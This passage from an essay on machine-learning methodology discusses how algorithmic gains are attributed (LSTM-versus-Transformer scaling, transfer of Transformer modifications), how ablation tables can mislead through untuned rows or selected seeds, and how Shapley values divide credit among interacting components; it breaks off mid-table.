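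Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and found a gain of 1,309. They split this into two parts, because early Transformers did not use their compute well. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most extra compute should go into size, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Correcting the balance accounts for a factor of 3.7, and replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed the Kaplan rule accounts for 352. (The 3.7 comes from published formulas, not an experiment, and assumes that developers followed each rule in its day.)

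The remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models. Together, all the innovations account for a factor of 3,360 out of the 22,000, which leaves only a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88 percent of the 3,360 when measured logarithmically.

This also explains how a single invention can look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a Transformer that is N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the reference would record a further tenfold gain over those years, even if nobody had improved the algorithm since 2018.

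The lines for the modern and Retro Transformers were nearly parallel, with slopes of 0.093 and 0.089, so the team treated the changes made after 2017 as independent of scale. That is a reasonable approximation, but the difference in slopes exceeds the fitting error they report. Taken literally, it means the benefit of those changes nearly doubles between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOPs. The team also infers that no single change in the bundle depends much on scale, but the experiment cannot rule out that two changes have opposite trends that cancel.

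### How far the lines can be trusted

The largest Transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimate over that distance. When the team changed the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction, with the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, still in the ICML 2026 listing, gives 6,930 instead of 3,360.

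The target is uncertain too. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to an order of magnitude. The near match between 3,360 and 22,000 is therefore weak evidence that the accounting is complete. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is better supported, since it held throughout the 25 percent test.

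*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, another research organisation, argues that the team understated the role of scale. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. In their latest revision, Gundlach and colleagues accept that better ways of scaling these models may have this effect, but say those methods came after the period they studied.

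Tuning is a more basic problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers of 4 to 268 million parameters with many random combinations of hyperparameters. The losses followed no recognisable curve with 4 or 16 combinations at each size, a rough curve with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

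By that standard, the LSTM study did little tuning. Gundlach's team tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, in shortened runs, and left the other settings fixed. Poor tuning hurts the smallest models most, which makes a fitted line too steep. The true gain grows more slowly with scale than the table suggests if poor tuning affected the Transformers more than the LSTMs, and faster if it affected the LSTMs more. The team point out that their Transformer slope agrees with an earlier, careful study. They found very little work on LSTM scaling to compare with, and concede that a thorough search might improve the LSTM's slope.

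Lourie and colleagues defend small experiments but advise against long extrapolations. Their curves predicted losses well across about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that range, the forecast depends mainly on the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and their estimates of that loss varied greatly between samples of runs.

The paper's example is the choice between pre-norm and post-norm, which took researchers nearly three years to settle in favour of pre-norm. Pre-norm also scaled better in the paper's small models. In the extrapolated curves, it stayed ahead if both designs shared a minimum loss, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each design could have its own.

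Gundlach and colleagues also assume a shared minimum. They have some support for this, since separate fits gave values close to 1.9 for all three families, and the total gain changed little when they tried other values between 1.6 and 2.2.

### Moving modifications to a common codebase

Factors other than model size can also change a component's effect. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why few of the many proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They rebuilt the changes in one codebase and compared each with the same baseline, a Transformer with 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, with a few exceptions, and tried to match either the parameter count or the number of operations. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on language understanding, summarisation and question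 answering, and separately trained each design on English–German translation.

Most modifications did not help. Of the 51 variants, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six beat it on both that loss and all four tasks. Three of the six were activation functions, one was RMSNorm, and two were mixture-of-experts designs with far more parameters.

Narang and colleagues noticed that the successful changes tended to be of three kinds. They were minor, or they added parameters or computation, or their inventors had developed them in the same codebase that the study used. The authors considered five explanations for the failures:

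- **An unusual codebase.** They thought this unlikely, because one of the Transformer's inventors had written the implementation and it had produced leading results.
- **Unusual tasks.** Their tasks covered most common uses of the model.
- **Too little tuning.** They argued that a useful change should not need special settings.
- **Bugs.** They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all six approved it.
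- **Failure to transfer.** The modifications may depend on details of the original implementation or application.

They favoured the last explanation, which fits the evidence, but they dismissed tuning too quickly. In a case study, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat its first result, but the best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265. The baseline's loss was 2.182, so tuning and a slightly larger model together closed about 60 percent of the gap.

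### A test at two sizes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, without tuning each one separately, and averaged each model's accuracy over twelve benchmarks. Across three seeds, the baseline's average had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell short by more than two, and seven were in between.

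The paper reports two successes after correcting for the number of comparisons: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which mixes pre-norm and post-norm. Both are less certain than the paper suggests, because the test treats a standard deviation from three runs as exact. A separate test with three seeds of Softpick gave p = 0.0053, above the corrected threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

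The team then trained 13 of the 20 designs at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds they tried. Post-norm is known to become unstable in deeper networks, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Two other designs also failed to finish. An ablation at the smaller size would not have revealed these failures.

Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a smaller model can reliably show whether a change helps, though not which change helps most. The claim that it reliably shows whether a change helps is too strong, because all seven comparisons use the same single run of the larger baseline. An unlucky seed in that run would have made all seven modifications look better than they were.

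The ranking also changed. Softpick fell from first place to sixth, while a combination of QK-Norm (which normalises part of the attention calculation) and the GeGLU activation function rose from seventh to first. At the smaller size, that combination's advantage had been within the noise, so a team that kept only the statistically significant changes would have discarded it.

Loss can also be a poor guide to which changes matter. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing the usual attention weighting with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4 percent but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. In their method, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. This held on the few tasks they used to compare pre-norm with post-norm, but the sigmoid result suggests that it may fail for some changes to attention. The 22,000-fold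 estimate and the attempts to explain it concern only efficiency, so they would not capture this kind of drop in accuracy.

### From a small ablation to a large model

An ablation at one scale supports a claim about that scale. A team that compared a Transformer with an LSTM at 10^16 FLOPs could have correctly reported a 14-fold gain. But if the fitted lines hold as far as 10^22 FLOPs, the gain there would be about 90 times as large.

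Measuring the gain at a second model size shows whether it is growing or shrinking, and a third size can test a forecast made from the first two. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves for pre-norm and post-norm at 4 and 34 million parameters, then checked them at 134 million. Such small runs take relatively little compute, because compute grows with the square of the model's size when data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 1,024 at 34 million. If the tuning is thorough and the forecast succeeds, a team has good grounds to predict the effect in a model about ten times larger, with the same data and a similar recipe.

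A null result in a small model is weak evidence about a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes "compute-dependent" advances, which give little benefit in small models, or even harm them, and help only with large amounts of compute. If removing a component from a small model changes nothing, researchers can say that a model of that size does not need it. To say the same of a large model, they would have to show that the effect stays near zero as the model grows.

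## How often papers omit ablations, and how ablation tables mislead

The studies of PPO, ScaleRL and Transformers aimed to trace gains to their sources. But most machine learning papers aim to present a new method, and their authors may treat ablations as an extra. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe the resulting problems in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*.

### A complaint about unexplained gains

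Lipton and Steinhardt argue that because peer reviewers prize technical novelty, authors have a reason to emphasise a complex new model even when the improvement came from something less impressive, such as cleaner data or a longer hyperparameter search. Too often, they write, authors propose many changes without proper ablations, although a single change may have produced the whole gain. A paper with five improvements looks like more work than a paper with one, even if four of the five do nothing and its authors skipped the experiments that would have shown this. Readers then assume that they need all five.

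Lipton and Steinhardt's main example comes from language modelling. Researchers had published several complicated architectures that appeared to beat the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997. Melis and colleagues (2018) compared the designs under the same conditions and found that better hyperparameter tuning explained the published improvements. *Position* (2024), an essay on empirical research in machine learning, quotes their conclusion that "standard LSTM architectures, when properly regularized, outperform more recent models". (Regularisation keeps a network from memorising its training data.) Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures.

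The result applies only to the LSTM's rivals at the time. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant, since Transformers later outperformed LSTMs at every size Gundlach's team tested.

None of this shows how common the problem is. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote to provoke a debate at a workshop and say they do not offer a balanced view. They took their examples from established researchers, including themselves, to avoid singling out students. They also cite many papers with good ablations and only speculate that the bad habits are spreading.

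### What reviewers ask for

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes the reviews of every submission, even rejected ones. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025), a test of how well language models plan ablations, draws on about 89,100 reviews of 22,800 papers submitted to the 2023 to 2025 conferences. For nearly half of the papers, at least one review contained the letters "ablat". Some of those reviewers may have been praising an ablation or asking about one already in the paper, so Abramovich and Chechik used a language model to pick out the reviews that proposed a specific new ablation. That left 5,960 papers, or 26 percent of the total.

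Abramovich and Chechik then checked a random sample of 50 of these papers. In 41 of them, the authors had accepted the proposal as valid and added the ablation, either in their reply to the reviewers or in a later version. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 69 and 90 percent. If the sample is representative, about one ICLR submission in five lacked an ablation that a reviewer proposed and the authors then added.

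Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because authors have a strong incentive to please reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared review scores before and after authors replied. At ICLR 2025, 56 percent of papers whose average score rose were accepted, compared with 8 percent of those whose score stayed the same. Replies backed by evidence, a category that includes new experiments, tended to go with higher scores. Authors may therefore run an ablation even if they consider it pointless. The count of 41 also does not show how many of the added ablations changed what the paper could claim.

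Kargaran and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a language model, to label the weaknesses that reviewers raised in reviews of 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. The most common criticisms of experiments were weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations and poor reproducibility. They instructed GPT-4o to choose from a fixed list of labels even if the connection was as weak as 1 percent, which may have inflated the count for every label on the list, including missing ablations. They also sampled evenly across papers with different outcomes in the rebuttal phase, so the proportions in the sample may not match those at ICLR as a whole.

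The list's separate label for unfair comparisons, where authors tune their own method but not the others, is not among the four most common criticisms of experiments. Unfair tuning may be rarer, but it is also harder to spot. A reviewer can see that a table is missing a row, but the paper may not report how many learning rates the authors tried for each row.

### Why requests do not measure omissions

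The 26 percent may overstate or understate the share of ICLR papers without ablations. A paper with ten ablations is counted if a reviewer asks for an eleventh, while a paper with none can be missed if its reviewers focus on other faults. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviews of low-rated papers mostly criticised unclear writing and weak experiments of other kinds. Searching for "ablat" also misses reviewers who request an ablation without using the word, for example by asking what would happen without the second loss term.

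The share of papers that receive a request for another ablation also depends on the number of reviewers. ICLR papers in the AblationBench collection had about four reviews each. If each reviewer asked for another ablation in 7 percent of reviews, regardless of what the paper contained, the chance that all four reviewers of a paper would refrain would be 0.93⁴, or about 0.75. About a quarter of papers would then receive at least one request, which is close to the observed 26 percent. Real reviewers surely pay more attention to the paper than that, but we can't tell from the total how much more.

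To measure how often papers omit ablations, researchers have to read the papers and exclude those where an ablation would make no sense, such as purely theoretical work.

### A count from cybersecurity

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that uses generative adversarial networks (GANs) to defend computer systems. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial examples and the other to tell them from real ones. Security researchers use GANs mostly to detect abnormal activity, and sometimes to create artificial examples of rare attacks for training a detector.

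The latest version of the review covers publications from January 2021 to June 2026. It found 231 with original experiments and recorded what each one reported:

| Reported in the paper | Papers (of 231) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with another method or baseline | 207 | 90% |
| Some measure of spread | 52 | 23% |
| An explicit ablation | 31 | 13% |
| A statistical test | 24 | 10% |
| Repeated runs | 16 | 7% |
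| A confidence interval | 9 | 4% |
| The random seed | 2 | 1% |

The main problem, shown in the first and third rows, is that most papers showed their system did better than something else, but few showed that the GAN was the reason. These systems often combine a GAN with a feature selection method, a separate classifier and several other parts, and a comparison with a rival system changes all of them at once. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues point out that to credit the GAN, researchers need to compare the system with a matched version that lacks it and keep the other major parts fixed.

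The 13 percent may be somewhat too low. The review counted only explicit ablations, so a paper that trained its detector with and without artificial attacks, but called the version without them a baseline, may have counted only as a comparison. The reviewers also could not obtain the full text of 410 of the 718 reports they sought, and all 410 came from one database. They do not know how many of these would have qualified, and papers behind a paywall may differ from the rest. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for ablations to be normal practice in this field.

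Applying the figure elsewhere would be risky. ICLR reviewers often discuss ablations, which suggests that authors there expect to be asked for them, but many of the cybersecurity papers come from journals with different customs.

Medicine seems to lack a comparable count. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 deep learning papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 37 percent compared their performance with a state-of-the-art model, but its headline results include no figure for ablations. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* rates studies on five criteria: the description of the data, validation, performance measures, reproducibility and practical use. A study could do well on all five without an ablation. These measures are more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a system works on its patients than to a researcher deciding which part of the system to copy.

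### Surveys of seeds and tuning

It is easier to check whether a paper contains an ablation than whether the ablation is any good. An ablation's quality depends partly on seeds and tuning, which other surveys have covered.

Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher, summarises a survey of authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. A large majority of those with experiments had tuned their hyperparameters, almost half of them by hand. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models in the search. Most authors also tuned their baselines. They typically reported four results for each model on each task, and about half used a different seed for each experiment.

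Four runs are better than one but often not enough. With the noise assumed in the earlier seed calculation, an effect would have to be at least about 0.7 points to be detectable.

*Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* gives a bleaker picture, reporting that researchers typically judge new methods by a few scores from a single training run and that a survey of papers at a top conference found eight poor practices in wide use. The two accounts may differ because Varoquaux's figures come from authors describing their own work. Only 36 percent of the NeurIPS authors and 49 percent of the ICLR authors responded, and careful experimenters may have been more willing to answer. Neither account includes the number of runs used for ablations in particular. Authors short of computing time might well run the main experiment several times and each ablation once.

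### Ablations that cannot hurt the paper

A cosmetic ablation is one that could not have shown the paper's claim to be wrong. In the simplest case, the ablation table never tests the claim. Suppose a paper claims that artificial attacks generated by a GAN improve an intrusion detector. Its ablation table varies the number of layers, the layer sizes and the feature selection method, but every row includes the GAN. Whatever the scores are, readers can't tell from them how much the GAN contributes. The table may still satisfy a reviewer who only checks that the paper has an ablation section.

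Other tables do test the claim, but in a way that makes a bad result unlikely, for example through the choice of what replaces the removed component. Suppose the detector catches 80 percent of attacks without the GAN and 88 percent with it, so the ablation seems to show a gain of 8 points. If the team had instead copied the few real examples of rare attacks until they were as common as the others, the detector might also have reached 88 percent. In that case the gain comes from balancing the data, and the GAN does no better than a much simpler method. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues ask for both comparisons for this reason.

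Authors can also choose which rows to print. In the invented example with eight scores, a paper about the robust loss, B, could report that B alone adds 6 points to the baseline and leave out the row showing that removing B from the full system lowers the score by only one point. A cumulative table in a favourable order would show B adding 7 points. Readers can't work out the missing row from the printed scores.

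### Untuned rows

An ablated system can also lose simply because nobody tuned it. Suppose a team wants to know what an extra layer is worth, and these are the (invented) scores at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70 | 68 |
| 0.003 | 67 | 70 |

The team tunes the full system, chooses a rate of 0.001 and keeps it for the ablation. The layer appears to add 2 points. If the team had tuned both versions, each would have scored 70, and the layer would have added nothing. If they had started from the simpler system and kept its best rate, the layer would have appeared to lower the score by 3 points. All these measurements are correct, but a team that tunes only the full system will tend to find that its components help, because the settings were chosen with every component in place.

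The same bias affects the comparison between the full system and the baseline, which amounts to ablating every change at once. *questionable practices ml*, a catalogue of such habits, calls tuning baselines less than one's own method "baseline nerfing". Melis and colleagues found its effects across a series of papers.

Engstrom's team avoided the problem by searching for the best learning rate for each of the sixteen versions of PPO they tested. This multiplies the number of training runs by the number of rates tried, which may be why researchers who tune their main system carefully do not always repeat the search for every row of an ablation table.

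### Lucky rows

When each row of an ablation table comes from a single run, chance can make a useless component look helpful. Krishnamachari describes ablations with one seed and one test setting as a common failure. The same author adds that a component may help on average but do harm under extreme conditions, which a single setting would not reveal.

Published ablation tables could show gains in nearly every row even if the components were useless, because researchers choose which components to keep. Suppose a team tries ten changes that have no effect. It compares one run with each change to a separate run without it, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71. On average, five of the changes will look harmful by chance, and the other five will beat their comparison runs by an average of 0.71 × √(2/π), or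 about 0.56 points. If the team keeps only the five that scored higher and reports the same runs as its ablation table, every row will show a gain.

The team need not have been dishonest. It kept the changes that seemed to work, but it measured their gains on the same runs it had used to choose them. Krishnamachari recommends designing and tuning a method on one set of tests and reporting final numbers on another. Rerunning the five surviving changes with fresh seeds would serve a similar purpose here, because it would show an average gain near zero.

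A less innocent version is to give the full system more runs than its ablated versions. If the team trains the full system with five seeds and keeps the best run, but trains each ablated version once, the full system's score will on average be 0.58 points above its true mean. Every component will then appear to be worth 0.58 points more, on average, than it is. The catalogue of questionable practices calls this use of many seeds the "golden seed".

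### How common are cosmetic ablations?

No survey appears to have counted misleading ablation tables. Existing surveys record whether a paper has an ablation, how many runs its authors report, or how they tuned their models. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues warn that their table shows only whether an item is present, not whether it was done well.

Of the 231 cybersecurity papers, 31 had an ablation and 16 reported repeated runs. Even if all 16 were among the 31, that leaves 15 papers with an ablation, nearly half, that did not report repeating any run. The true number is probably higher, because the 16 papers with repeated runs are unlikely to have all included an ablation. Some authors may have repeated their runs without saying so. The estimate also covers only missing repeats, which are one of the ways an ablation table can mislead.

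A full count would be difficult because the reviewers would have to identify each paper's main claim, decide which experiment could have contradicted it and check whether the table contains that experiment. There is no record of a missing row unless the authors publish their code and logs, and only 17 of the 231 cybersecurity papers made any material public. The tuning used for each row is equally hard to reconstruct.

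### Reasons to leave ablations out

Authors who omit ablations have some good excuses, the best of which is cost. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that limited computing power can make ablations impractical, and Varoquaux considers the cost of training the most likely reason authors report so few runs. One leave-one-out run of ScaleRL took 16,000 GPU-hours, more than many university groups could afford for a whole project.

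The excuse is less convincing for small models. In the cybersecurity review, 90 percent of the papers compared their system with something else. A team that can train a rival method for comparison can usually also train its own system again without the GAN.

Authors also have little time to run ablations that reviewers request. At ICLR 2025, they had about two weeks between the release of the reviews and the original deadline for replies. A run as long as ScaleRL's would barely fit into that period, leaving no time to tune the ablated version or repeat it. A late request for an ablation therefore encourages a quick experiment with one seed and no tuning, which proves little. Authors could avoid this by running the ablation before they submit, but they can't predict every request.

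Page limits also force authors to choose between experiments. This explains a short table, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the row that tests the main claim, and authors can usually put a longer table in an appendix.

Some authors suspect that reviewers ask for ablations out of habit, since a missing ablation is an easy criticism to make of almost any paper. In Abramovich and Chechik's study, authors accepted 41 of 50 proposals, which suggests that most were at least reasonable, though the pressure to agree makes the figure hard to interpret. It would be more informative to know how often a requested ablation led authors to withdraw or weaken a claim.

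Incentives also discourage the most useful ablations. Kargaran and colleagues modelled reviewers' ratings and found that criticism of a paper's novelty had the strongest association with the rating, ahead of criticism of its experiments. The association need not be causal, and their model predicted ratings only moderately well, but it fits Lipton and Steinhardt's account of peer review. An author who reports an ablation showing that the new component does nothing addresses criticism of the experiments but invites more damaging criticism of the paper's novelty.

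An ablation is not always the best way to understand a result. Lipton and Steinhardt call it neither necessary nor sufficient, and give the example of a test in which models answer questions about news articles. Researchers who studied the questions found that a model could answer 73 percent of them from a single sentence. Only 2 percent required several sentences, and the rest were ambiguous or contained errors. Simpler models beat the complicated ones on this test. Removing a module for combining sentences might have shown that it added little, but researchers had to read the questions to learn that few of them required it.

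How much ablation a paper needs depends on its claims. If a team reports that five changes together raised a score by 10 points, a fair comparison between the full system and the baseline is enough. If the team also says which of the five produced the gain, it needs an ablation. A team that cannot run one can leave that question open.

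## Dividing a gain among changes that interact

A team that has run every ablation must still decide how to divide credit for the gain among the components. In the invented three-component classifier, neither the leave-one-out effects nor the add-one effects summed to the total gain, and the credit each component received in a cumulative table depended on the order of the rows. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and researchers now apply it to components of machine learning systems.

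### The Shapley value of a component

A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when it arrives, over every order in which the components could arrive. Let v(S) be the score of the system that contains only the components in the set S, and let n be the number of components. The Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = sum over every S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

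The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the components in S come before i, since those components can be arranged in |S|! ways and the ones after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what i adds to S.

For component A, the filter that removed wrongly labelled examples, the calculation has four lines:

| Already present | Orders (of 6) | Score without A | Score with A | A adds |
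|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 66 | 67 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 60 | 69 | 9 |
| B and C | 2 | 67 | 70 | 3 |

A's Shapley value is therefore (2 × 6 + 1 + 9 + 2 × 3)/6 = 28/6, or about 4.67. The same steps give 3.67 for B and 1.67 for C.

| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4.67 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3.67 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1.67 |
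| Sum | 7 | 12 | 10 |

This ranking differs from both others. B was last by the leave-one-out measure but now ranks ahead of C, because B adds 6 or 7 points in half the orders while C never adds more than 3. A and B tied by the add-one measure, but A now leads by a point, entirely because it works better with C. A and B each score 66 alone, but A with C scores 69 and B with C scores 67.

Calculating A's share from the interactions is shorter and gives the same result. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved, so A gets its own 6 points, half of the −5 it shares with B, half of the +3 it shares with C, and a third of the three-way −1, for a total of 4.67.

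### Four conditions

Shapley's case for the formula is that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to the total gain, here 70 − 60 = 10.
- Symmetry: if two components add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get the same credit.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any set gets nothing. (C adds nothing alone but 3 points once A is present, so it is not a null player.)
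- Linearity: if the score is an average of two scores, such as accuracy on two test sets, each component's credit is the average of its credits on the two.

Leave-one-out effects meet every condition except efficiency. A cumulative table in a fixed order violates symmetry. If a team adds two identical filters and either one alone produces the full gain, the table assigns the whole gain to whichever comes first, while the Shapley value assigns half to each.

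Efficiency and symmetry are natural requirements for dividing a gain. Linearity is convenient but harder to defend as a matter of fairness. Other rules satisfy the remaining three conditions without it, so the claim that the Shapley value is the only fair division depends on how well linearity can be justified.

### HyperSHAP: from default settings to tuned ones

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to hyperparameters. Its "ablation game" starts with two configurations, a default and a tuned one. For any set of hyperparameters, a hybrid configuration takes those settings from the tuned configuration and the rest from the default. The set's value is the hybrid's score on validation data. The Shapley values divide the improvement from default to tuned among the hyperparameters.

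Wever and colleagues also compute the interactions, as in the earlier example. Ten hyperparameters have 1,023 separate effects and interactions, which is too many to read, so they summarise them with terms for groups of hyperparameters up to a chosen size. Groups of up to three would leave 175 terms. On four benchmarks, such a summary reproduced the scores of the coalitions almost perfectly, but that test used a second game, which measures "tunability", instead of the ablation game.

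In the tunability game, a coalition's value is the best score achievable by tuning only the settings in that coalition. Wever and colleagues applied both this game and the ablation game to a Transformer language model with four hyperparameters: the initial learning rate, the momentum, and two settings for how the learning rate decays. In the ablation game, which used the scores of 16 hybrids, the initial learning rate accounted for most of the gain. For the tunability game, they took the best of 10,000 random configurations for each of the 16 coalitions. Here learning rate and momentum were equally important, with a negative interaction between them. Tuning the momentum could have brought a similar improvement, but the search had happened to tune the learning rate.

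Both answers are correct. The ablation game explains why this tuned configuration beats the default, while the tunability game shows which settings are worth tuning. A researcher who used the ablation game to decide what to tune would wrongly conclude that momentum does not matter.

### Following a single path

An older method needs far fewer systems. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, start from the default settings and try each change on its own. They keep the change that helps most, try each of the others on top of it, and continue until they reach the tuned settings. This amounts to a cumulative table in which the results at each step determine which change comes next.

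They tested it on solvers, which are programs for hard logic, optimisation and planning problems, and measured running time. An automatic tuner had changed 21 of the 26 settings in a logic solver called SPEAR and cut its mean time from 570 seconds to 1.3. One setting, which controls how the solver picks the next variable to work on, produced 99.92 percent of that gain.

The mean counts every failed run as 3,000 seconds. With 302 test problems, even one failure would add almost 10 seconds to it, so a mean of 1.8 seconds after the first change implies that no failures remained. The median time hardly changed, from 0.50 seconds before tuning to 0.53 after. The setting prevented failures, but nothing suggests that it made a typical problem faster to solve.

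A single path can mislead when the effects of changes overlap. Fawcett and Hoos also ran the method backwards, starting from the tuned settings and undoing the least useful change each time. For a planner called LPG, on one set of problems, the two directions identified different pairs of settings as most important. The first two changes on the forward path gave 86 percent of the gain, and the top pair from the backward path gave 88 percent on its own. Since these sum to 174 percent, either pair must be able to produce most of the gain that the other produces.

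On the forward path, the second pair of settings was changed 25th and 26th and added only about 5 percent. One of the two has an effect only when the other takes certain values, so changing it alone often did little, and the method changed other settings first. Suppose for simplicity that the two pairs together gave the whole gain. The first and second pairs would then get 86 and 14 percent of the credit in one order, 12 and 88 percent in the other, and 49 and 51 percent under the Shapley value.

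Wever and colleagues criticise the path method for ignoring interactions, and this case supports their criticism. But Fawcett and Hoos mainly wanted a short list of changes that keeps most of the gain, and such a list is useful even if another would work equally well. In each of their five test cases, one to four changes were enough to produce over 95 percent of the gain.

### The number of runs

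Suppose a team has made ten changes and trains each system with three seeds:

| Method | Systems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 33 |
| Single path, chosen step by step | up to 56 | up to 168 |
| Every subset | 1,024 | 3,072 |

At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the budget of one ScaleRL ablation, the last row would take 49 million GPU-hours.

Permutation sampling reduces computation by using only a random sample of the possible orders. For each sampled order, the researcher starts from the baseline, adds the components one at a time and records the gain from each. Averaging these gains over many orders estimates every component's Shapley value at once, and the estimates still sum to the total gain.

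The standard error of an estimate is s/√m, where m is the number of orders sampled and s is the standard deviation of the component's contribution across orders. In the three-component example, A adds 6, 6, 1, 3, 9 or 3 points depending on the order, so s is 2.6. With 25 random orders the standard error is about 0.5 points, and halving it requires a total of 100 orders.

Ranking two components is harder. A's contribution minus B's ranges from −5 to 8 points depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 5.1. A's true lead is 1 point, so a researcher would need to sample about 105 orders for that lead to be two standard errors from zero.

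Sampling orders is unnecessary with three components, since eight systems give the exact answer. But if two of ten components differed in the same way, 105 orders would pass through roughly 500 different systems, about half of all the subsets. With twenty components, the same 105 orders would still be enough, because the error depends on how much the contributions vary and not on the number of subsets. Those orders would need at most about 2,000 systems, compared with over a million subsets.

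Noise between training runs adds little to the variation across orders. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier seed calculation, A's standard deviation across orders rises from 2.6 to 2.7. A team whose changes interact strongly should therefore use its runs to try new orders before it repeats old ones with new seeds. The baseline and the full system are exceptions, because they appear in every order and an unlucky run of either would shift all the estimates in the same direction.

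### Predicting scores instead of measuring them

The number of subsets matters less if a model can predict their scores. In *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*, Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues (2017) replaced the real runs in the path method with predictions, which made it 33 to 14,727 times as fast. Wever and colleagues also used predicted scores in their HyperSHAP experiments. On a benchmark with ten hyperparameters, an ablation game took about two minutes and a tunability game took nearly eight and a half hours.

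*Concorde* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values on a larger scale, to divide a processor's performance among its parts. Its model predicts how many clock cycles a processor needs per instruction and covers 20 design parameters, such as cache sizes and the number of instructions the processor can decode at once. Simple formulas first estimate the limit that each part would impose if every other part had unlimited capacity, and a small neural network then corrects for the interactions. After some preparation for each program, a prediction takes less than a millisecond. Computing the Shapley values across many programs took more than 143 million predictions and about an hour.

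Errors in predicted scores carry over into the credits calculated from them. If every predicted score is within ε of the truth, the difference between two scores can be off by up to 2ε, and so can a Shapley value, which is an average of such differences. A pairwise interaction combines four scores, so it could be off by up to 4ε. Wever and colleagues give a limit of 2ε for interactions, which seems too low. Concorde's average error is about 2 percent, so a part that changes performance by 1 percent could easily get the wrong credit unless the errors on similar designs cancel.

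The larger obstacle for machine learning researchers is the data such a model needs. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues trained theirs on a million simulated examples, and one of the HyperSHAP benchmarks is built from 2,000 configurations per dataset. A team that has invented a new loss function has no such collection, and if it had the resources to build one, it could probably test the subsets it cares about instead.

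### Subsets that cannot run

The Shapley formula needs a score for every subset, but some subsets make no sense. Suppose a team adds a new optimiser, E, and then tunes a setting, F, that exists only in that optimiser. The baseline scores 60, the system with E scores 66, and the system with both scores 70. There is no natural score for F alone, and the credits depend heavily on what the team does about it:

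| Treatment of F without E | Credit to E | Credit to F |
|---|---|---|
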